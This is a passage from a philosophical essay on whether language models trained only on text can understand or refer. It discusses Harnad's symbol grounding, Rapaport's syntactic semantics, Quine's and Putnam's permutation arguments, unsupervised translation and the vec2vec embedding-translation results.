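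In *Language writ large*, a paper written as a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) admits that this surprised him, but he still denies that the model understands anything. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from sensing and acting on things, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal descriptions. A description can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in it. GPT-4 has no grounded words, so Harnad concludes that it cannot acquire even indirect grounding from the definitions in its training text.

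GPT-4 can nevertheless provide indirect grounding for other people. Suppose a hungry woman on an island reads in its output that the striped grey mushrooms are poisonous. To use the warning, she must be able to recognize mushrooms, stripes and the colour grey. The source of the warning doesn't need these abilities, so a printed field guide would serve her equally well. The guide is reliable because people who knew mushrooms wrote it, and when GPT-4's answer is reliable, it is because such people wrote some of the text it was trained on. Harnad calls the words of both dictionaries and language models "parasitic" on their authors' grounding.

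This explains how a model's sentences can be true and useful, but not how it produces suitable sentences that nobody has written before. To explain that, Harnad lists nine factors, several of which concern regularities in what people write. People mostly follow the grammar of their language. If a conjecture by the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, their sentences also reflect limits on what humans can think. Harnad also speculates that an enormous body of text may, as a whole, have a pattern that resembles what it is about, although a single word such as "cat" looks nothing like a cat.

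Another factor is categorical perception. Two shades on either side of the boundary between green and blue look more different to people than two shades of green that are equally far apart. Learning to sort difficult cases, such as cancerous and healthy cells, can produce a weaker effect of the same kind. The effect also occurs in neural networks, where learning to sort inputs makes the network's representations of things in the same category more alike and those of things in different categories less alike. Harnad asks whether something similar happens when a model learns categories from descriptions, and whether this partly makes up for the model's lack of senses.

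Harnad presents these ideas as hunches and does not test them. They also make his conclusion harder to defend. If large amounts of text resemble the world closely enough to keep a model's answers sensible, a critic can say that the resemblance is a kind of grounding. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues along these lines that texts "somehow mirror the world" and that language models already understand, in an elementary sense, what they write. Harnad replies that such regularities restrict a model's output but never connect its words to anything but other words.

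Harnad does not think that connecting language models to cameras and robot arms would ground them. He thinks grounding has to be built from the bottom up, one category at a time, and that adding a camera to a system already trained on text would produce only a toy version of it. When Harnad gave a talk at the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's institute, Bengio disagreed. He said that the models have "another kind" of understanding, and that the methods behind their verbal abilities could be extended to sensing and probably to movement.

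Harnad's position here is hard to reconcile with his 1990 paper, which proposed to test grounding by whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its words refer to. A system that learned "horse" from text and only later learned to pick out horses could pass this test. Harnad's main complaint in 2025 is that nobody has explained how the word "cat" in the text-trained part of a robot would connect to the cats the robot recognizes. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, but the lack of one does not show that the order of learning matters. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* takes a position between Harnad's and Bengio's. It treats understanding as a matter of degree, and holds that text-only models have none while models that combine text with other kinds of input have a shallow form.

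### Does the start have to be sensory?

The dictionary argument shows more convincingly that a learner needs a starting point than that the senses must provide it. Its mathematics assumes that a reader must know every word in a definition to learn from it. Blondin Massé and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since people often follow a definition without knowing every word, and suggest requiring the reader to know only *r* per cent of the defining words. If *r* is 50, a reader who knows only "water" can learn the six-word dictionary. "Water" lets her learn "liquid", which is half the definition of "vessel", and "vessel" lets her learn "container". But a reader who starts with no words knows 0 per cent of every definition, so she can never learn a first word if *r* is above zero.

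The starting point could be partly innate. Blondin Massé and colleagues mention this possibility and set it aside. Fodor defended a much stronger version, partly because no single feature seems to be common to everything we call a horse or, in Wittgenstein's example, a game. Without a common feature, a learner has nothing to extract from experience. Harnad replied that horses must share detectable features because people identify them so reliably, but that people may understand more abstract categories through descriptions. Neural networks have since learned to recognize horses in photographs, which supports his claim about horses. Even innate concepts would not make the dictionary sufficient, because a child born with the concept of a horse would still have to find out which Chinese word expresses it. Much like the codebreaker, she would have something to match the words against but no direct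 way of matching them.

The initial grounding also doesn't depend on any particular sense. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and learned language through touch. Harnad counts her as fully grounded because she could still handle, smell and taste things and learn from the results. Blind people's knowledge of colour likewise suggests that talk can make up for a great deal of missing experience. These cases don't refute Harnad's claim, but they weaken it by showing that quite limited contact with the world may be enough.

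A more serious difficulty comes from words like "if" and "not". Harnad exempts them from grounding because there is nothing to point to, and says that learners can pick up their use from the way they occur with other words. He therefore accepts that people can understand some words without connecting them to things. A critic can ask why the same could not be true of "seven", "because" or "reason". Harnad would say that the definition of "reason" eventually leads back to words that people learned through experience, but this does not show that anyone's understanding of "reason" depends on that connection. Real dictionaries give the critic some support, since their core words are no more concrete than most others.

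Sensory contact does not always settle what a word refers to either. Harnad discusses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal that turns out to be fool's gold. Harnad thinks "gold" could have been the right word for the real metal all along, even if every sample so far had been fool's gold. If so, the features people learned to detect did not determine what they were talking about.

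Finally, a circle of definitions is not necessarily empty. The equations *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = 2*x* − 4 define each unknown in terms of the other. Someone who tried to find *x* by looking up *y*, and *y* by looking up *x*, would never finish. But together the equations have exactly one solution, *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. Blondin Massé and colleagues' reader learns one word at a time, so she could never solve a dictionary this way, but perhaps a learner who considered all the definitions at once could. However, anyone who solves the equations already understands numbers, addition and multiplication, while the first-language learner understands nothing yet.

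## Can relations among words be enough for understanding?

Anyone who thinks relations among symbols are enough for understanding has to explain how a learner who understands nothing yet could begin to understand. In *How to Pass a Turing Test*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2000) gives two arguments that such a learner could. He calls his theory "syntactic semantics" because it denies Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics.

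The theory is about what he calls markers. A marker is any mark or pattern that we can recognize again and tell apart from others, whether or not it means anything. Written words are markers, and so are patterns of activity in the brain.

### Counting meanings among the markers

Rapaport follows the philosopher Charles Morris, for whom relations among markers belong to syntax and relations between markers and other things belong to semantics. The semantic relation pairs words in a set *W* with their meanings in a set *M*. If we combine the two sets into one, *W* ∪ *M*, and count everything in it as a marker, the pairs stay the same, but each now connects two markers, so the relation is syntactic by Morris's definition.

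So far this only reclassifies the relation. Putting the word "kettle" and an actual kettle in the same set doesn't help anyone who has only the word. Rapaport therefore adds that the meanings a person works with are already inside her head. When someone points to a tree and says "tree" to a child, light from the tree causes one pattern of activity in her brain and the sound causes another. She learns the word by connecting these two patterns, since neither the tree nor the sound gets into her head. A computer could make the same kind of connection. Rapaport's example is Cassie, a program that stores what people tell it as a network of linked nodes. When someone shows Cassie a picture, it adds nodes for what is in the picture and can link them to its nodes for words.

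One system in the head can help interpret another. *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007) cites Stanislas Dehaene's proposal that people represent numbers as words, Arabic numerals and positions on a mental number line. The line, which is also in the brain, gives "seven" and "7" a kind of meaning by placing them between six and eight.

However, "tree" seems to refer to trees, not to anyone's inner representation of trees. Rapaport replies that we have no direct access to trees. He asks the reader to look at a small light about ten feet away, first with one eye and then with the other. The light seems to shift against its surroundings, and anyone who crosses their eyes sees two lights. There is only one light, so he concludes that we directly see only inner images. He doesn't doubt that the light exists, but thinks we have access to it only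 through those images.

The experiment shows that seeing depends on what happens inside us, but it doesn't show that we see the inner images *instead of* the light. A sailor who looks through a scratched telescope still sees the ship. Rapaport himself helps his critics when he says that Cassie doesn't have to understand its network, only to understand other things *with* it, as people understand things with neurons they know nothing about. By the same reasoning, a person could see a tree with an inner image, and her word "tree" could be about the tree.

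A reviewer of the 2000 paper similarly objected that if a word gets its meaning from an inner representation, this is surely because the representation is related to something outside, so the word is still indirectly linked to the world. Rapaport answered that this link is merely causal. It explains how the marker got into the mind, but from then on the marker works through its relations to other markers, and we can explain how it works without knowing its history. He is following what Fodor called methodological solipsism, the policy of studying a mind as if nothing else existed, without denying that other things do.

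This answer is good for explaining what someone will think or say next. If a perfect hologram had caused the child's tree marker, she would have gone on to say the same things. But the relations among her markers don't determine whether she is right when she says there is a tree in the garden. If understanding a sentence includes knowing what would make it true, as Lewis thought, then an account of her understanding has to include the garden.

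Another objection is that a network of markers is as closed as a dictionary. Rapaport replies that the brain is closed in the same way, because everything we learn from the senses reaches it as neural firing. But when somebody moves a kettle, the firing changes in the brain of anyone watching, while the dictionary stays the same.

Even if the first argument succeeds, it doesn't show that relations among *words* are enough. Many of the markers in the enlarged network come from seeing and touching things, and a mapping from English to English receives none of these. Rapaport describes how a network could start from words. When the program Cassie receives a new word, it creates a node whose only content is "whatever this word expresses", and later sentences connect that node to others. But if Cassie receives only sentences, all the other nodes begin the same way, and Cassie is in the same position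 as Harnad's first-language learner.

Rapaport's experience in libraries illustrates the problem. He never studied the rules for Library of Congress catalogue numbers, but picked them up by looking for books. He could have learned from the numbers alone that they consist of a letter, a numeral, a full stop, another letter, another numeral and a year. But he needed the shelves to discover that the first letter stands for a subject and the second is usually the author's initial. Even if his perceptions of the shelves were inner symbols too, as he insists, he could not have got them from the numbers.

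### Understanding a domain in terms of itself

The second argument begins with the fact that we often understand one thing through another, as the Finn understood Hungarian through Finnish. Rapaport reasons as follows:

1. To understand one domain by interpreting it in another, a person must already understand the other.
2. If she understands the second domain only by interpreting it in a third, she must already understand the third, and so on.
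3. This can't go on for ever, so the series either stops at a last domain or returns to an earlier one.
4. If it stops, she understands the last domain in terms of itself. If it returns, the domains in the circle amount to one large domain, which she understands in terms of itself.
5. Understanding a domain in terms of itself is being practised at handling its markers.

It follows that all understanding rests on what he calls syntactic understanding. His main example is understanding a logical system through its proofs. Suppose a student's only rule is that from *P* and *P* → *Q* she may write *Q*. Given the lines *p*, *p* → *q* and *q* → *r*, she can write *q* and then *r*. With practice she learns to see at a glance which lines she can reach, to spot mistakes and to find shorter proofs. She can do all this even if nobody has told her that the arrow means "if … then" or that *p* might stand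 for "it is raining". Similarly, a pupil can solve 2*x* + 3 = 11 by moving the 3 across, changing its sign and dividing by 2, without thinking of an equation as a pair of scales that has to balance.

We would naturally say that the student understands the system. She can't say what *p* → *q* is about, but nobody has given it a subject, so she hasn't missed anything. English sentences, however, are usually about something. Someone who handled them as expertly as the student handles her proofs, without knowing what any of them was about, would have missed most of what there is to understand.

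Interpretation has to stop somewhere, and Rapaport even suggests that the symbols we think with don't mean anything and "just are". But it is less clear that only handling markers is left when interpretation stops. When a woman hears "Pass me the kettle" and reaches for the kettle, she isn't translating the sentence into another language. She also seems to be doing more than rearranging symbols, because she ends up with a kettle in her hand. Rapaport would say that as far as her mind is concerned, the sight of the spout and the feel of the handle are just more markers. But that was the conclusion of the first argument, so the second argument relies on the first and can't support it independently.

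### Helen Keller at the water pump

Rapaport thinks that Helen Keller was once in something like the position of the man with the rulebook in Searle's Chinese Room. Keller was deaf and blind, and she was six when Anne Sullivan became her teacher in March 1887. Sullivan gave her things and spelled their names into her hand with finger movements. Keller soon learned to copy the movements, but she later wrote that she had not known she was spelling a word, or even that words existed. She called it "monkey-like imitation".

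By the start of April Keller could spell 25 nouns and four verbs, but she mixed up "mug" and "milk" and mimed drinking whenever she spelled either. On 5 April Sullivan took her to the pump, had her hold a mug under the spout, and spelled "water" into her free hand as the water ran over the other. Keller dropped the mug and stood still. Then she asked for the names of the pump, the trellis and Sullivan, and within a few hours she learned 30 new words.

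This can't have been the first time she connected a word with a thing. Weeks earlier she had spelled "c-a", made her sign for eating and pushed Sullivan towards the door to get cake. Rapaport suggests that at the pump she learned that some things are *names* of others. In terms of Cassie's network, she already had and could use a link between "water" and water, but she had no node for the relation of naming, so she could not think about that relation. Once she had that node, she could sort her markers into words and things, and ask what anything was called.

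The historical evidence for this is thin. Keller wrote her account years later and admitted that she could not always separate fact from fancy. She remembered confusing "mug" with "water", but Sullivan wrote in letters at the time that the confusion was between "mug" and "milk". Still, Rapaport's reading explains why Keller suddenly asked so many questions better than the idea that she had only learned one more word.

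Keller's case less clearly supports the view that relations among words are enough. Long before Sullivan came, she pulled people to mean "come", pushed them to mean "go", and had a sign for hunting eggs in the grass. As Rapaport says, the spelled word "water" had no meaning for her, but she already understood what it came to stand for, "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand". Sullivan believed that children need experiences to talk about before they can use language intelligently. Keller always had more than words to learn from, though she later learned a great deal from books and descriptions, including words for sights and sounds, some of which she at first used like a parrot.

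### Meaning as role

Syntactic semantics is a form of conceptual-role semantics, which is roughly the view that an expression's meaning depends on the role it plays in a person's language or thinking (*Conceptual Role Semantics*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) traces this view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars. His *Advertisement for Semantics for Psychology* (1986) suggests that the ink marks people read as an "A" in Edinburgh might be an "H" in Chicago. If so, even which letter a mark is depends on how people use it.

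The view is most convincing for words like "and". From "It is cold and wet" we can infer "It is cold" and "It is wet", and from those two sentences together we can infer the original. A person who reliably makes these inferences, and doesn't make invalid ones with "and", seems to understand the word fully. There is no object we could show her to add to her understanding.

Sellars's account explains why "red" is different. He distinguished three kinds of move speakers make. They enter language from perception, as when someone sees a ripe tomato and says "That's red". They move within language, for example from "That's red" to "That's coloured". And they leave language for action, as when a man says "I'll put the kettle on" and then does so. A word's role includes all the moves speakers make with it.

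A mapping from English to English has only the moves within language. It can return "I'll put the kettle on", but this is another string, and returning it doesn't put the kettle on. When "There is a ripe tomato on the table" is typed in, the person who saw the tomato has already made the entry into language, and the mapping starts from her sentence.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. It would help to know what an entry requires. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at tomatoes responds to the right things, but it draws no conclusions from what it squawks, so a correct response to the world isn't enough for understanding either. Whatever an entry requires, conceptual-role semantics can cover more than relations among words. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) counts perception and decision-making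 as part of the role. On such a theory, a system with only text might have everything it needs to understand "and" but only part of what it needs for "red".

### More than fluent replies

Someone can accept both of Rapaport's arguments without concluding that every fluent system understands. A reviewer asked him about a computer that stored every meaningful conversation up to some enormous length and looked up its replies. Rapaport answered that the computer could not learn, and that nobody could compile such a list because nobody can predict every question or newly invented word.

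He himself requires the system to follow a whole conversation, including its ungrammatical sentences, and draw inferences from it. It must plan what to say, work out what the other speaker is trying to do, and learn about both the world and the language. It must also give up beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and remember having held them. In short, he says the system needs a mind. He thinks it could do all this by manipulating markers, and he allows the markers to be parts of a neural network.

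These requirements concern how a system produces its replies. A pocket calculator and a good student both give 6 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18. According to Rapaport, a computer that calculates such divisors can also understand them if it has a large enough network of information about them and about mathematics in general. The student might know that dividing by 6 reduces 12/18 to 2/3. The calculator may give the same answers without having this information.

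Rapaport makes about as strong a case for symbols as anyone, but even he thinks understanding lies in the organized activity that produces the replies. He doesn't hold that having the right function from English to English is by itself understanding English.

### Whether two people can mean the same thing

If a word's meaning is its role, it is hard to say which parts of that role matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* points out that the inferences a person accepts with one word depend on what she means by others. Unless we can separate the inferences that fix a word's meaning from the rest, each word's meaning depends on the whole web of inferences. Rapaport accepts this and identifies the meaning of a node with its location in the entire network.

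Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that such a view has absurd consequences. If a woman learns that her kettle was made in Leeds, her node for "kettle" gains a link, so the word's meaning changes slightly for her and no longer matches what it means to her neighbour. No two people would ever mean the same thing by what they said, and nobody could change their own mind. If the woman gave up a belief about kettles, her new belief would contain a slightly different concept, so it would not contradict the old one.

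In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2003) agrees that no two people ever mean exactly the same thing, but doesn't find this absurd. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought that communication would be impossible if they did. People who have walked along Piccadilly mean more by its name than people who have only heard of it. Russell argued that if everybody had to mean the same by such words, travellers could not tell anyone at home what they had seen.

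In Rapaport's view, speakers manage to communicate by negotiating meaning. A listener guesses what the speaker means, tests the guess with a question or remark, and revises it if the answer is surprising. Rapaport borrows an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a physicist warns her small son about electricity. The boy may have almost no idea what electricity is, but they can keep talking, and his idea can gradually become more like hers. Speakers can ignore differences between their ideas that never cause trouble.

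This is a believable account of how people manage, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the boy says that electricity is a kind of fire and his mother says it isn't, they seem to disagree about the same thing. But according to Rapaport, they share only the word. A two-factor theory can explain the disagreement more easily. Mandik (2011) describes such theories as combining the relations among a person's inner states with relations to the external world. On this view, "electricity" plays very different roles in the mother's and son's thinking, but both use it to refer to what gave him the shock.

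Fodor and Lepore themselves wanted to explain meaning mostly by relations between words and the world. Jackman explains that "dog" means dog, on the kind of theory they contrast with holism, because of some relation between the symbol and dogs. But reference alone can't distinguish "has a heart" from "has kidneys", which is a reason to include an expression's role in the language as well.

Rapaport thinks that the external factor does nothing to explain how someone understands. He imagines a second Helen Keller on a planet where a different liquid looks and feels just like water. She would have had the same experience at the pump, and he says that "water" would have meant exactly the same to her. A two-factor theorist can agree that the word plays the same role for both girls, and add that they use it to refer to different liquids. The role explains why they both ask for a drink in the same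 way. We also need the reference to explain why only one of them would be right if both said, "Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen."

The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once told Rapaport that he had overheard some chemists puzzling over the structure of a molecule. He thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense to him that way. He told them the solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it in terms of chemistry. Rapaport admits that he can't rule out misunderstandings of this kind, but thinks they don't matter as long as they have no practical consequences. This one probably would have had some eventually, since the chemists could try to make the molecule in the laboratory.

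## Remapping a language without changing its use

De Bruijn and the chemists would probably have discovered their misunderstanding eventually. Quine argued that a difference of this kind could extend across a whole language without anyone ever noticing.

### Quine's rabbits

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) first imagines two men who would always say the same things in the same circumstances but mean very different things by many of them. He expects the objection that a difference in meaning is no difference if it never affects what anyone would say, so he restates the claim for a single speaker. He says the totality of her sentences can be "permuted, or mapped onto itself" in a way that leaves all her dispositions to speak unchanged, yet pairs many sentences with others that are not even loosely equivalent to them. Her dispositions include what she would say in response to sights and sounds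 as well as to other people's remarks.

A word can be reinterpreted without changing its use if other words are reinterpreted to compensate. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". He then asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes when the man agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal, so "gavagai" might be a word for those. The linguist could point to the ear, then to the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Because an ear is not a tail, a yes would rule out rabbit parts, but only if the linguist translates the native expression in his question as "is the same as". If he translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the man's answer also fits rabbit parts.

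One odd translation usually requires others. Suppose a linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part". A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, but a native speaker will deny that there is a white gavagai. The linguist then has to translate "white" as something like "belonging to a white animal", and find a way to handle white snow. Quine never wrote a complete alternative translation manual for any language, and said only that he would try to make his thesis plausible. He also conceded that the more directly a sentence depends on what the speaker perceives, the less it can differ from the sentence it is mapped to. For example, mapping "It's raining" to "It's sunny" would change what people say when they look out of the window.

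In his later essay "Ontological Relativity", Quine applied the argument to English. When a neighbour says "rabbit", we could take her to be talking about attached rabbit parts, as long as we adjust our translation of her other words to match. Homophonic translation is much more convenient, but Quine thought nothing in her behaviour made it the only correct choice. The Londoner who hears "pants" the wrong way will probably find out, but nothing would ever correct someone who read his neighbour in Quine's way. Quine concluded that there was no fact for him to get wrong, and that what her words refer to depends on the translation manual we choose.

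### Swapping words

People easily confuse exchanging the words of a language with exchanging the things those words refer to. Readers can detect exchanged words if they have a longer text, but they can't detect exchanged referents from any amount of text.

Suppose a language has only two sentences, "Left is the opposite of right" and "Right is the opposite of left". If we exchange "left" and "right", each sentence turns into the other, so the text stays the same. An exchange that leaves a text unchanged is called a symmetry of the text. Someone who had only these two sentences could never work out which word was which. Adding "Most people write with the right hand" breaks the symmetry, because the exchange now produces "Most people write with the left hand", which is not in the text.

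Real texts lose their symmetries quickly. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained a model that could not learn the identity of any letter. An ordinary language model has a fixed vector for each symbol, but this one received a new random vector for each distinct character in every passage, so it had to treat "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" as the same text.

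Their toy language illustrates how such a model can still make progress. It has two letters and only two texts, *babbbb* and *ababab*. A reader receives a text that begins *aba* and doesn't know whether someone has swapped the letters. It could be the start of *ababab*, or of *babbbb* with the letters swapped. If the fourth letter is *b*, the reader knows that nobody swapped them, because undoing a swap would give *baba*, and neither text begins that way.

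The same thing happened on a larger scale when Huang and colleagues gave the model English in a simple substitution cipher. They trained a small network to read the original letters off the model's internal state. By the end of passages of about 500 characters, this network recovered the key to the cipher with an average precision of 99.6 per cent. Like a codebreaker, the model could use what it had learned from other passages about how the symbols of English text pattern together. It made much slower progress when the symbols were 32,000 words and word fragments instead of single characters.

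Huang and colleagues also proved that, given enough text, such a model can predict almost as well as one that knows the symbols, even if it never solves the cipher. If two keys are still possible, either the next symbol helps to decide between them, or both keys lead to nearly the same prediction. An ambiguity that remains after a very long text therefore hardly affects the prediction of what comes next. If the ambiguity is between "left" and "right", though, it might still matter to someone who is told to raise her right hand.

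### Swapping referents

Imagine a world that contains only a left hand, a right hand and a pen, with the pen in the right hand. Three sentences describe it:

- Left mirrors Right.
- Right mirrors Left.
- Right holds Pen.

No exchange of words leaves this text unchanged. "Mirrors" occurs twice and "holds" once, so exchanging them would change the text. "Right" and "Pen" have to stay where they are in the only sentence with "holds", so no other word can be exchanged with "Left".

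Now we leave the words alone and change what they refer to. Let *h* be a function that takes the left hand to the right hand, the right hand to the pen, and the pen to the left hand. Each name now refers to the next object along, and we adjust "mirrors" and "holds" to match:

| Word | Usual reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Left | the left hand | the right hand |
| Right | the right hand | the pen |
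| Pen | the pen | the left hand |
| mirrors | relates each hand to the other | relates the right hand to the pen, and the pen to the right hand |
| holds | relates the right hand to the pen | relates the pen to the left hand |

On the permuted reading, "Right holds Pen" is about the pen and the left hand, in that order. It is true because "holds" now relates exactly those two things. "Left holds Pen" is about the right hand and the left hand, and is still false.

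The method works for any text about any collection of things. The new "holds" relates *h*(*a*) to *h*(*b*) exactly when the old one related *a* to *b*, so every sentence keeps its truth value. This includes general sentences such as "Something holds Pen", because *h* uses each object exactly once. Adding more sentences cannot rule out the new interpretation, because they keep their truth values too. We can also replace the objects with three teaspoons, if we let "mirrors" and "holds" relate the right pairs of teaspoons.

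The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument famous, although the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had used a similar one in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know hardly anything about it except how many things it contains.

Putnam also showed that the truth conditions Lewis wanted from a theory of meaning don't settle what single words refer to, even though they cover every situation in which a sentence would be true. Suppose that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees whenever some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words refer to what they usually do. For all other situations, Putnam chose referents that make "A cat is on a mat" false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as it is with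 its usual meaning, although "cat" often refers to cherries.

This also undermines the comparison between a circular dictionary and a pair of equations. The equations have a single solution only if their numerals and signs already have their usual meanings. If we permute the numbers and reinterpret all the symbols to match, *x* can be any number instead of 3.

### What could rule out the odd readings

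Hardly anybody believes that "pen" might refer to left hands. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Putnam's conclusion "incredible" and tries to find where the argument goes wrong. He begins with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. This works because the other words in the detective's description already refer to things. But suppose we introduced our whole vocabulary this way, letting our words refer to whatever would make everything we believe true. Almost any world with enough things in it could then make our beliefs true on some reading. Putnam inferred that a theory which passed every possible test could not be false, while Lewis inferred that something besides the truth of our beliefs must constrain what our words refer to. The philosopher Azzouni similarly notes that fixing the truth values of a set of sentences does little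 by itself to fix reference.

Causation is an obvious candidate for what fixes reference, since pens, not left hands, cause people to say "pen". Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. If we add "Pens cause people to say 'pen'" to our beliefs, we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else, and the new sentence is also true on the permuted reading. Lewis replied that this confuses the constraint with a description of it. The theory requires pens to cause our use of "pen", which is more than requiring the sentence to be true on some reading. Lewis admitted that a determined sceptic can keep asking how the words of each answer refer, and that nobody can win an argument under those rules, but this doesn't make the answer false.

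Lewis preferred a constraint based on how natural the referents are. Some collections contain things that are really alike, such as everything made of silver. Others are jumbles, like his example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He proposed that the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making people's beliefs true and giving their words natural referents. The permuted "holds" relates a pen to a hand that isn't touching it. In a larger world it would be an arbitrary list of pairs, so the usual reading does better by this standard.

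If Lewis is right, longer texts can again help determine what words refer to. Naturalness excludes the strange readings that no text could exclude, but it doesn't determine which side "right" refers to, because left and right are equally natural. The sentence "Most people write with the right hand" can settle this, because once "write", "hand" and "most" have natural referents, it is true on only one of the two readings.

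The permutation argument is therefore a weak argument against machines in particular. If it showed that a text-only system's words cannot refer to anything, it would show the same about everyone's words. Putnam did allow observation to decide whether some sentences are true, but this constrains whole sentences, and the permutation preserves their truth values. A critic of machines has to name a further constraint that people satisfy and the machine does not. Causal contact with things may be one, although people dispute how much of it a language model has. Naturalness would not help the critic, because it concerns the things referred to and not the speaker's relation to them, so it would favour the usual reading of a machine's words as much as a person's.

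### Translation without parallel texts

Structure can't determine what a word refers to, but it can reveal a lot about which words in two languages correspond. Suppose a program measures how differently words are used in English texts, and finds a distance of 2 between "dog" and "wolf", 7 between "dog" and "ladder", and 8 between "wolf" and "ladder". In Hungarian texts on other subjects, it finds a distance of 2 between "kutya" and "farkas", 7 between "kutya" and "létra", and 8 between "farkas" and "létra". Only one way of matching the words preserves all three distances, and it pairs "kutya" with "dog", "farkas" with "wolf", and "létra" with "ladder". If "ladder" had been equally far from "dog" and "wolf", and "létra" equally far from "kutya" and "farkas", two matchings would have preserved the distances. The program couldn't have chosen between them, just as the reader who knew only that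 left and right are opposites couldn't tell which was which.

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of words, and the distances match only roughly. Programs therefore represent each word as a vector and look for a transformation that lays the cloud of English vectors over the Hungarian one. One method trains two neural networks against each other. The first moves English vectors into the Hungarian cloud, and the second learns to distinguish the moved vectors from real Hungarian ones. As the second improves, the first has to produce a closer fit.

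Translating whole sentences takes more work. In 2017 Guillaume Lample and colleagues used word matches of this kind as a rough starting point. Their system translated a sentence badly into the other language, then learned to recover the original from the bad translation. By repeating this many times in both directions, it improved without training on any sentence paired with its translation.

Programs can thus write something like the Hungarian-Finnish manual without help from anyone who speaks both languages. That is an impressive use of structure, but a manual written by a program is no more help to someone who knows neither language than a manual written by a person.

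### Translating between models

Language models also have something like private languages. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a vector, and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. But two models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that translates one model's vectors into another's. For each pair of models, the training data contained the first model's vectors for one million passages and the second model's vectors for a different million, so it never included both models' vectors for the same passage.

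Let *F*₁ translate from model 1 to model 2, and *F*₂ translate back. As in the method for words, a competing network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones. A translator could still produce realistic vectors that belong to the wrong passages, so Vec2vec is also trained to keep *F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) close to *x*. But a translator that scrambled all the passages on the way out and unscrambled them on the way back would pass that test. The system is therefore also trained to preserve how similar each passage is to every other. A scramble can preserve these similarities only if it is close to a symmetry of the whole cloud of vectors.

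To test the system, Jha and colleagues translated a vector and ranked 8,192 candidates by how close they were to the result. Random guessing would rank the correct one about 4,096th on average. For models built on different underlying networks, the correct vector came first 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Without translation it practically never did. In one pairing, removing the requirement to preserve similarities worsened its average rank from 2.6 to about 4,197, no better than chance. Removing the round trip was almost as damaging. With 10,000 training passages from one of the models, the system ranked the correct vector first only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent with 50,000. Training was so unstable that the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the vectors with simpler, linear transformations.

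Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence that models trained in similar ways converge on one universal way of representing texts. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after an earlier conjecture about neural networks in general. The models all learned from texts written by people, which may be enough to explain why their representations are similar, although the name suggests that the representations are similar because they reflect the same reality. Two models trained on different halves of a library of fantasy novels would probably represent dragons in similar ways, even though dragons don't exist.

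Vec2vec turns one list of numbers into another, which can be useful to somebody who already understands one side. Jha and colleagues used only the translated vectors of company emails to extract some information about up to 80 per cent of the emails, depending on the models, as judged by GPT-4o. A thief who stole the vectors could learn from the results because she can read English.

One experiment included CLIP, a model trained on pictures together with their captions, so pictures have influenced the vectors it gives to texts. Translation from other models' vectors into CLIP's ranked the correct vector first in at most 35 per cent of cases, and almost never for some models. Translation out of CLIP reached 72 per cent at best. All the test items were texts, however, not pictures. If a system learned to match the vectors of words with those of camera images, without being told which belonged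 together, it could begin to name what the camera was pointing at. That would be some referential competence, but only the matches would come from structure, and the link to things would come from the camera.

### What learners can prove from text

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to establish mathematically how much meaning a perfect learner could get from text. They studied programming languages, where the meaning of an expression is its value. Programmers often write tests such as "assert x == 3", which stops the program unless *x* equals 3. They usually expect these tests to pass, so code contains many clues about which expressions are equal. The researchers imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program, and always gets the right answer. The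 learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that shows, for every such place, which of them are equal.

If each expression has the same value everywhere, as in arithmetic, the learner can give equal expressions the same representation. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents an expression by the position of the first string equal to it. "2+2" and "1+3" both get the position of "4". But these positions are no more informative than Katz's numbers for senses. The learner knows that "2+2" and "1+3" are equal, but not which number they stand for. If we permuted the numbers that the numerals stand for and reinterpreted the plus sign to match, the learner would receive all the same answers.

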